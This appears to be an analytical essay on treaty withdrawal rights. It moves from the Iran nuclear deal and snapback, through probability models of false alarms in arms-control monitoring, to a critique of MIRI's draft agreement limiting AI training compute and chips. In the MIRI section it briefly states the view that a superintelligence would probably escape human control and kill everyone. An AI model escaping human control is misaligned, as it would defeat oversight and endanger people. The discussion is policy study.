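By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in place and an estimated 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 49 times the deal's cap. Of that uranium, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 per cent (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). That 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

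On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its ordinary inspection agreement because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran had announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th. The visit did not take place, and a year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

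Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September, according to a United Nations briefing. Opponents argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2025) that the three governments had skipped the required first stage, the deal's own dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, as another United Nations (2025) document records. Their reply is sound under the text, which sets no time limit, but a complaint made more than five years earlier could hardly have covered what Iran had done since.

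Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China could not block it. It restored penalties but did not restore any nuclear limit or get inspectors into Fordow. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for reports under the restored UN resolutions.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva. By June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency's board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate, according to the UK government (2026). The board referred Iran in September, the first such referral in 20 years (Murphy 2026).

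In mid-November the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kg was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work and that Trump suggested he no longer needed a deal. Iran had not left the NPT, but argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Grossi proposed "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors returning on those terms would start without a reliable inventory.

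### Whether partial steps preserve an agreement

Iran argued that small, reversible steps put pressure on the other parties without destroying the deal. The record up to the end of 2020 gives this some support. Iran announced each step, left the inspectors in place and kept something back to bargain with. Other governments could see that Iran was 1 per cent over a cap, and had no need to assume the worst. FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the deal, estimated in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) that after four steps Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, had fallen from about 8–12 months to 6–10. That still left months for diplomacy. If Iran had dropped all its commitments in May 2019, the Europeans would have had much more reason to use snapback at once.

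The same analysis contains the best argument against the claim. Iran could have shipped out its surplus uranium within weeks and switched off its extra centrifuges, but FDD pointed out that its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced models. They also gained experience with uranium metal, a material used in bomb cores that the deal had barred them from working on, when they made 3.6 grams of it in February 2021.

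Each step also made the next one easier. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. Ignoring losses, for each uranium-235 atom a plant has to remove about 113 other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, 22 more to reach 20 per cent, about 3 more to reach 60 per cent, and roughly half an atom more to reach 90 per cent. Iran made its 20 and 60 per cent uranium from gas it had already enriched to up to 5 per cent, so the small breach of July 2019 supplied the material for the large ones of 2021.

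The bargaining failed, though it is hard to say how much the steps contributed. The Europeans could not give Iran what it demanded, the United States kept its sanctions, and the attack on Natanz came just before Iran moved to 60 per cent enrichment. Iran also had reason to think that openness was dangerous, since both rounds of bombing followed critical findings by the IAEA.

Partial resumption probably gained time in 2019 and 2020, when Iran suspended limits but kept the monitoring. It became much harder to reverse in February 2021, when Iran treated the monitoring as one more commitment to suspend. The words "in whole or in part" in paragraph 36 allowed both steps. The naval powers were more careful in 1936. Under their treaty, a party that used the escalator clause could build bigger ships but still had to report them. A similar rule in the Iran deal would have let Iran enrich more in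 response to American sanctions but required it to keep the monitoring. Iran might still have broken such a rule, but it could not have cited paragraph 36 to justify doing so.

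## What happens when the trigger cannot be verified

When Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, nobody doubted that the American sanctions it complained of had returned. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building weapons usually lacks that certainty, so it may end an agreement that was working or stay bound while the rival cheats.

### How much suspicion justifies resuming

Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival is violating the agreement. Let L be the loss from staying bound while the rival cheats. Let C be the damage from resuming the banned activity when the rival was honest, including the arms race that may follow and the lost goodwill. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years.

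A government that stays bound expects to lose p × L, and one that resumes expects to lose (1 − p) × C. Resuming is the better choice when p is above a threshold, p*:

p* = C / (C + L)

A government can make the mistake of resuming while the other side is complying, or of holding back while the other side is cheating. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should resume once it thinks cheating is more likely than not. If wrongly holding back is 99 times as bad as wrongly resuming, it should resume once it puts the chance of cheating above 1 per cent.

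Suppose p, the probability that a rival is cheating, starts at 10 per cent, and monitoring raises an alarm in 60 per cent of the years in which a rival cheats and in 5 per cent of the years in which it is honest. Of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would be cheating, and 60 of those would set off an alarm. Of the 900 honest rivals, 45 would set off an alarm too. An alarm therefore raises p to 60 out of 105, or about 57 per cent. A year without an alarm lowers it to 40 out of 895, or about 4.5 per cent.

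| Evidence | p | If L is 19 times C (p* = 5%) | If L is 4 times C (p* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | Resume | Stay |
| Monitoring, quiet year | 4.5% | Stay | Stay |
| Monitoring, alarm | 57% | Resume | Resume |

Without monitoring, the government with the 5 per cent threshold withdraws at once and the agreement fails, because p, the probability that its rival is cheating, is already 10 per cent. The government with the 20 per cent threshold stays in at first, but p rises over time. If an honest rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of starting to cheat, p reaches 19 per cent after two years and 23 per cent after three, so the agreement collapses in the third year even though nobody has seen anything suspicious.

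C and L are political judgements, so two governments with the same evidence can reach different decisions. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it could accept.

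### The cost of false alarms

False accusations can also end an agreement between honest parties. If monitoring produces a false accusation against an honest party in 5 per cent of years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. When two honest parties monitor each other, the chance that at least one faces a false accusation in that time is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

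Whether the accusation ends the agreement depends on how much trust the parties have built up. If governments never change their policy, two quiet years lower p to about 2 per cent, and an alarm in the third year raises it to only 19 per cent. A government with a 20 per cent threshold would overlook that alarm. But if an honest rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of starting to cheat, a good record soon goes out of date. Quiet years then never lower p below about 4 per cent, and any alarm raises it above 50 per cent.

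Inspectors could insist on stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose that this cuts false alarms to 1 per cent of honest years but halves detection, to 30 per cent of violating years. Over ten years, the risk that two honest parties face a false alarm falls from 64 to 18 per cent. However, after a year without an alarm, p would be 7.3 per cent, so the government with a 5 per cent threshold would resume anyway.

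These figures rest on assumptions that may fail:

- Each year's evidence is independent of the last. If the same quarry blasts cause a false alarm every year, fewer honest parties will face accusations, but those few will face them repeatedly. If a cheat hides where monitors never look, a second quiet year adds nothing to the reassurance of the first.
- The government knows how often its monitoring is wrong. If the true rate of false alarms is 20 per cent, an alarm raises p only to 25 per cent. A government that believes the rate is 5 per cent will be far too sure of itself.
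- Resuming prevents the whole of L. If the rival is so far ahead that resuming prevents only half the loss, the 20 per cent threshold rises to 33 per cent.
- The rival's conduct does not depend on how the government would respond to cheating. This is the least realistic assumption, because a rival that is thinking of cheating will consider what happens if others find out.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". He expected little from world opinion because its "memory is so short", and doubted that economic sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

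Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé divided these military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement. Punitive measures, such as a larger military build-up, go further and leave the violator worse off than before.

A resumption right only lets the injured party do again what it had given up. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent. A cheat that expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does. If others would detect its cheating 60 per cent of the time, they would need a penalty worth more than two-thirds of what it would gain if undetected to deter it.

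Iklé exaggerates a little, because a state caught cheating also loses the agreement, which may have been sparing it a costly arms race. But he was right that stronger deterrence also places a greater burden on the injured state, which has to spend more on defence and risk fiercer competition. Both are part of C. If L is 4 times C and a harsher response doubles C, the threshold for using that response rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The government would therefore need better evidence to punish a violation than to match one.

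### Punishing partners who have kept their word

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if another firm overproduces but also if demand drops. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

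A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, the expected loss cancels the gain and nobody cheats. Price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price below the trigger. In the paper's numerical example, this has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening in any week, so the firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average before each ten-week price war, even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

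In Green and Porter's model, the firms know that weak demand caused the low price. They have to start a price war anyway, because otherwise any of them could overproduce next time and blame demand. In the belief model, however, a government resumes only because it suspects its rival. For arms control, Green and Porter's argument implies that a state that always forgives ambiguous alarms encourages its rivals to cheat in ways that raise only ambiguous alarms.

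Arms control fits this theory poorly in some respects. All the firms see the same price, whereas intelligence agencies keep their evidence secret and may disagree about whether there has been an alarm. Firms can also end a price war on schedule, but engineers keep the knowledge they gain from building a weapon. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tests the theory in a laboratory and finds that monitoring helps people cooperate, but that permanent price wars describe their behaviour better than temporary ones. If governments behave the same way, a single false alarm could end an agreement permanently.

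### Monitoring that exposes too much

Better monitoring would ease most of these problems. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to it. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the amount the agreement saves both sides by preventing an arms race or a war, and is therefore the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheat's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 10 per cent, G is 50 and k is 1, an agreement without monitoring survives only if S is at least 40. If τ is 60 per cent, that minimum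 falls to about 6. The model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman say would make agreements harder to sustain.

An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum level, because inspectors looking for a banned weapon may learn other things that would help their government in a war. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

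One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both his bodyguard and the concealment of weapons. Inspections were risky for Saddam, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and discounted the lack of direct evidence because Iraq had hidden so much before. That reasoning is valid up to a point. If monitoring catches only 10 per cent of violating years, a year with no detected violation lowers p from 10 per cent to just 9.5. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have accepted full inspections safely. This is hard to know, since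 a government already working to remove Saddam might have found other grounds for war.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that show compliance without revealing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile plant at any time, then decided it could not accept the same inspections itself. For the INF Treaty it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its armed forces more than weaken them.

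*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology that gathers more evidence of compliance may also expose more military secrets. Daley warns of a vicious circle in AI agreements. A state that fears espionage restricts access, its rival demands more access to settle the remaining doubts, and that demand increases the first state's fear.

### The right to leave as insurance

False alarms can destroy an agreement, which is a reason to leave out the right to resume or withdraw. But some governments would refuse to join without that right, and Helfer (2005) adds in *Exiting Treaties* that those that did join might accept only shallower commitments.

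The earlier numbers show why a government might refuse. Suppose that L is 19 times C for one government, as before, and that C is the value of a working agreement. If the government can never leave, joining gives it a 90 per cent chance of gaining C and a 10 per cent chance of losing 19 times C. That is an average loss of C, so it stays out. If it can leave after an alarm, before the cheating has done any harm, it can expect to gain about a tenth of C, so it joins. The right to leave is valuable here only because the government can use monitoring to decide when to leave.

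Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that weak states want an exit right as protection against later policy changes, especially where other members can outvote them. They find support for this insurance theory in data on international organizations founded between 1945 and 2014. Arms treaties seldom change by majority vote, so this evidence applies to them only in part.

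In a study of the ozone treaties, the legal scholar John Setear has argued for barring exit altogether, because parties that expect to deal with each other indefinitely have more reason to cooperate. Helfer replies that this ignores governments still deciding whether to join.

### How an unverifiable right changes behaviour

A government that wants to leave anyway can use a suspicion that nobody can disprove as a pretext. Suppose a fifth of governments would resume this year whatever they saw, and the rest would do so only after an alarm. If the chance of an alarm in a given year is 10.5 per cent, as in the example above, then a government that resumes and cites secret intelligence has about a 70 per cent chance of using a pretext. A sincere government will have trouble convincing others, particularly after cases such as North Korea's complaint of biased inspectors when it gave notice of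 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The right also encourages governments to maintain a standby capability, as the United States did for atmospheric tests after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the earlier example of breakout time, standby plants cut a government's lag behind a secret violator from 27 months to 12. If L shrinks in proportion, from 9 times C to 4 times C, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and that government can be more patient. But the plants may frighten its rival. If the rival's initial suspicion doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, a quiet year lowers it only to 9.5 per cent, more than twice the earlier figure.

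Each party must also allow for the other's false alarms. Suppose B's monitoring wrongly accuses A in 5 per cent of years, and B would respond by quietly rearming. If A knows this, then before looking at its own evidence it should put the chance that B is violating at 14.5 per cent instead of 10. A quiet year then lowers that probability only to 6.7 per cent. If A's threshold for resuming is 5 per cent, it resumes, which makes B's mistaken suspicion true. Suspicion between two parties can also draw in a third. Under the unratified Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for example, an American test in response to suspected Chinese tests could lead Russia to test too.

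A state may still prefer to violate the agreement secretly, because the other parties remain bound until their suspicion reaches their thresholds for acting on it. If they catch the violator, a vague resumption right lets it claim that it believed they were cheating first. A treaty can remove this excuse by treating any unannounced resumption as a breach. An attractive exit option may also lead some cheats to leave openly. In an experiment that Helfer describes, players could leave a game for a fixed payment, and those who cheated left more often than those who cooperated. The Soviet Union, however, stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention because leaving openly would have given up the advantage of surprise.

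### Remedies

A consultation period gives a government time to check an alarm before acting on it. Roberts lists several bodies that treaties have created for such questions, including the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 and the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission. Consultations are of limited use unless they produce new evidence. Suppose an inspection during the consultations would detect 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly flag 2 per cent of honest parties. A clean result would lower p from 57 to 12 per cent. That would satisfy a government with a 20 per cent threshold but not one with a 5 per cent threshold, which would need an inspection that catches more than 96 per cent of violations.

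If the parties agreed to resume only after both an alarm and a failed inspection, the risk that a false accusation would end an agreement between two honest parties within ten years would fall from 64 to 2 per cent. But they would detect cheating in 54 per cent of the years in which it occurred, instead of 60 per cent. Waiting for the inspection would also give a cheat time to carry on working or clean up its laboratories, so inspectors would need access within days.

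A proportional response limits the harm from a wrong decision. In 2014 an article published by the Carnegie Endowment opposed leaving the INF Treaty over Russia's banned missile. It instead recommended better detection and tracking of cruise missiles over Eastern Europe, which would deny Russia some of the benefit of cheating. Suppose such a defence costs a tenth of C and prevents nine-tenths of L, where L is 4 times C. A government with this option should end the agreement only if p exceeds about 64 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. The alarm in the example, which puts p at 57 per cent, would justify the defence but not resumption.

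Few defences are that effective, and a purely defensive response lets the cheat keep whatever it has built. Iklé would add that such a response hardly deters anyone. If a government responds by exceeding a limit, the treaty should also set when the extra activity must stop, as the firms in Green and Porter's model set the length of their price wars. Otherwise a temporary response to a false alarm may become permanent.

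A neutral body could establish the facts. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor might have full access but report only whether a state was complying, which would protect the state's other secrets. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep out American spies.

Neutral findings would still be more persuasive than one government's intelligence. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would find "authoritative and impartial". Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and that this failure damaged trust in later American claims. He adds that governments may dispute the evidence because that is easier than acting on it. A neutral panel cannot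 make governments willing to act, but it would make its evidence harder to dispute.

The panel should also report how confident it is. Daley proposes that a jointly trusted panel assess the methods for monitoring AI agreements, and publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges while keeping sensitive details secret. This would also be useful when a panel investigates an alleged violation. A finding of "not proven" would not reassure a government with a 5 per cent threshold, because the chance of a violation could still be several times higher than that.

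## A draft AI agreement that bars resumption after withdrawal

In November 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would let a state withdraw but try to ensure that it could not resume work on artificial superintelligence. MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably escape human control if built with present methods and kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it. A navy can respond to a rival's oversized battleships by building some of its own and so restore the balance, but the researchers believe that a country that resumed work on superintelligence in response to a rival would only add to the danger.

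### Caps, chips and a council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each could block the other. A Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

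The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. In an earlier version, *Article IV* allowed a run if an international agency did not respond within 30 days, so the later draft gives each government much more power over the other's research. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement.

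These caps are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft sets low caps because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms improve. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much compute. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be 60-fold a year for developers catching up with existing models, which would make a fixed cap out of date within months.

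Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, has to be in a declared and monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightened this definition by adding a limit on the cluster's memory. Owners may keep using their chips for permitted work, such as running existing models. This is one of the main attractions of membership, but it also makes withdrawal dangerous, because members keep data centres where they could start a banned training run as soon as the monitors left.

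### Article XV, line by line

The agreement has unlimited duration. Article XV repeats the supreme-interests clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) almost word for word. The withdrawing state must notify the Technical Body 12 months in advance, four times the NPT's notice period. But unlike the NPT, the agreement does not require the state to say which extraordinary events led it to leave. This is a strange omission in an agreement drafted with so much concern about withdrawal, and adding one sentence would fix it.

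During the 12 months, the state must help the other parties certify that after withdrawal it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", including any above the caps. In particular, it must either send its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable. In the November draft, the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, approves whoever takes control of the equipment. In the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, the international agency would have done so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses.

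The last paragraph keeps a former member subject to Article XII, which permits other states to stop it by force. A withdrawing state must also acknowledge that cooperating during the notice period helps everyone avoid the use of force.

The draft leaves several practical points open. Article XV sets no timetable within the 12 months, so a withdrawing state could keep all its chips running until the last few weeks. The article names only clusters above the 16-chip limit for removal, so a state could keep 63 smaller ones, with about 1,000 chips in total, and try to network them after the inspectors left. If China or the United States withdrew, nothing in the draft would suspend its seat on the Council. It could therefore veto every proposed destination for its own chips, although it would then have to disable them.

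### What Article XII permits

Article XII applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Any party may then take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

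A party that takes Protective Actions must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use them to seize territory or change a government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measures that meet these conditions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

The condition is easier to meet than it looks because, under the definitions in Article II, the parties assume that anyone who exceeds the training caps without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A former member that trained a large medical model could therefore face the same response as one that was trying to build superintelligence.

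### Why notice alone is weak

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. The length of a training run in seconds is its total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and this speed.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
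| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the five years in the table to two. The choice hardly affects the argument, because a state with 100,000 chips could pass the cap within a day either way.

A notice period gives other states more warning only if the withdrawing state respects it. Under the 1936 naval treaty, the three months' notice added little to the warning Japan got, because the American battleship Iowa took 32 months to build. A training run on 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 7 hours, so 12 months' notice would give other states 12 months and 7 hours of warning. If the withdrawing state ignored the notice period, they would get only the 7 hours.

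A state that had decided to leave would have no reason to stop at the cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not itself be a catastrophe, since developers had gone well past that level by 2025, but in a year 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times the cap. Engineers would also need time to collect data and test their code, though a government could do much of this quietly before giving notice. The state might not even need a new model if older ones could already do dangerous work. According to the draft, the models that existed in August 2025 probably could not do much to advance superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since.

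This is why the authors want the chips gone before the state leaves. They estimate that a country with neither chips nor a supply chain for making them might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. The draft also lets the Executive Council limit the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no member can stockpile enough to shorten its breakout time after withdrawal. The Council must also consent to transfers of chip-making equipment, and is supposed to consider whether the buyer might leave the agreement. The NPT sets no comparable limit on its members' enrichment plants.

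The duty to disarm has the same weakness as the notice period, because both depend on the withdrawing state to comply. North Korea expelled inspectors before it announced its exit from the NPT, and a state that did the same under this agreement would still have all its chips. The draft would be safer if a withdrawing state had to switch off its covered clusters on the day it gave notice. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip has no power than to determine what a running chip is computing, and Article VII already requires owners to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify.

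### Whether a great power would sign

Governments have wanted supreme-interests clauses mainly so that they could respond to a rival's weapons. Article XV does not allow that response. If the United States became convinced that China was secretly training a banned model, it could withdraw only by surrendering or disabling its own chips, while China kept whatever it had hidden. The right to withdraw would therefore offer little protection, because using it would weaken the injured party.

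Whether the bar on resumption is a defect depends on what a superintelligence would do. A government that shares MIRI's view loses nothing by giving up the right to resume, since it expects its own superintelligence to be as deadly as its rival's. But suppose a government puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and thinks that otherwise the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. It has good reason to fear a ban, because a rival that cheated would probably win. It might still join, but it would be unlikely to agree to give up the right to resume if it caught the rival cheating.

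MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible starting point in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other "has enough doubt to give it pause". The second power would be more likely to withdraw, and Article XV would require the most of it.

A member of the team answered a similar objection online, arguing that neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would look attractive, because a state outside the agreement would get no AI chips or would risk having others disrupt its projects. This argument is persuasive for countries that import their chips, but less so for the United States, whose companies design most of them, or for China, which is building its own supply chain. The team member also said they had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, because the team had no special expertise in them, and expected governments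 to negotiate heavily over them.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks). It suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. MIRI's caps apply to both, so an army that relied on AI would have to give up its clusters when its government withdrew, which might well be during a crisis.

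MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assumes that governments would adopt the draft in stages. In its scenario, the United States and China first track chips at home, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later test inspections and negotiate binding limits. Years of such practice might reduce each side's fear that the other will cheat, but they would not change what happens to a state that withdraws.

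A government could also try to avoid Article XV by suspending its obligations instead of withdrawing, because the draft does not exclude suspension for a material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The United States could accuse China of a breach, suspend its obligations as it did with the INF Treaty, and argue that it did not have to hand over its chips because it had not withdrawn. The draft is meant to deny members a right to resume, but suspension would come close to giving them one. The draft could close this gap by requiring a party that suspends to keep its chips under monitoring.

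### Enforcement against the United States or China

Scher (2025) described a series of escalating responses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared. They range from extra inspections through sanctions and asset freezes to the destruction of AI infrastructure. Scher's examples were North Korea and Iran, and the written draft adds the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All three targets were far weaker than the states acting against them, and none had nuclear weapons when other states bombed it or first imposed sanctions. Neither the United States nor China could strike the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and each depends heavily on trade with the other.

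The paper's partial answer is that chips kept in a limited number of known sites are easier to disable, and a state that expects to lose its data centres within days gains little by breaking out. That would be equally true for both powers. But the threat to disable the data centres has to be believable, and a president would need to be very sure of the danger to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country over a training run.

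In a later post, MIRI accepts that states leaving the coalition pose an outsized risk, because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware. It also describes how the agreement might collapse. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line", and others with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race too if they doubt they can stop it. So members might resume even if the text barred it.

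*The Coalition* compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that governments that believed superintelligence threatened their survival would make great sacrifices to stop it, even against a powerful violator. The comparison explains why rivals might join better than why they would stay. MIRI concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A great power would be most likely to withdraw once it stopped believing in the threat.

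### Licensed force as a pretext

Article XII lets the state that wants to act judge whether the evidence is credible. Supreme-interests clauses give states similar discretion, but a government that misuses Article XII may bomb another country rather than just leave a treaty. The stakes that MIRI describes also lower the evidence needed to justify an attack. If a government thinks that failing to stop a real superintelligence project is 9,999 times as bad as attacking a harmless data centre, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the data centre hosts such a project is enough.

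The Council's review would do little to restrain the great powers. It takes place after the attack, and because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, while smaller members could not.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict, so the parties could not create a wider right to use force by agreement among themselves. A state that had never joined would have an especially strong objection.

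Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, whether or not a treaty allows it. By writing the practice down, they can add conditions, such as the public statement and the ban on regime change, and make the consequences of a breakout clear in advance. They have a point, since the NPT contains no rules on when a member may attack another's nuclear plants, and their absence did not prevent the strikes on Iran. But the draft also commits the other parties not to retaliate, which would make an attack on false grounds less risky for the attacker than it is now.

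Scher cited the strikes on Iran as a precedent in August 2025, but said that nobody yet knew how effective they had been. They have become a worse precedent because inspectors have since lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on data centres might similarly leave nobody sure how many chips had survived or who held them.

### Hardware barriers to withdrawal

The paper mentions three stronger ways to prevent a party that withdraws from using its chips, but the draft agreement includes only what the paper calls minimal deterrence methods.

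Under the simplest arrangement, American and Chinese officials would install off-switches in each other's covered clusters, and either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would remove the need for bombing. If one side used its switch, the other would probably do the same, and both would lose their AI services. MIRI might tolerate this, since neither could then train a superintelligence, but the economic damage would be enormous. A false alarm or a hacker could cause the same damage. A state planning to leave would also physically hold its chips, and could try to disable the switch first.

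A licence avoids part of that problem because the chip stops working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, so a state that leaves cannot keep its chips running just by disconnecting them. However, a large cluster would need a very short licence. With a 30-day licence, a state with 100,000 chips could leave on the day of renewal and still perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. To keep that state below the cap, the licence would have to expire in less than 7 hours, whereas 28 days would be short enough for 1,000 chips. A licence that counted operations instead of days would work for clusters of any size, provided that the owner could not tamper with the counter.

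These licences would cover only newly made chips, but AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so most of the unlicensed stock would eventually become obsolete. The greater problem is that a government could refuse to renew a rival's licences during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence lapsed would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder to stop a country that had actually withdrawn.

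The other suggestion is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. This does not depend on secure chips, and the owner would have to invade or deceive the host to get its hardware back. But the host would need to resist pressure from a superpower, which few countries could do. The host would also need a great deal of electricity. Scher estimates that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 100,000 of them would use about as much as 100,000 homes. Military and intelligence agencies would also be very reluctant to run secret work on foreign soil.

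Off-switches and licences are not ready either. Scher and colleagues think current chips have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote controls. In 2025, they expected controls able to withstand a capable state to take another two to five years to develop, drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others. They hope engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips within one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on inspectors at the data centres and on a withdrawing state's willingness to give up its chips.

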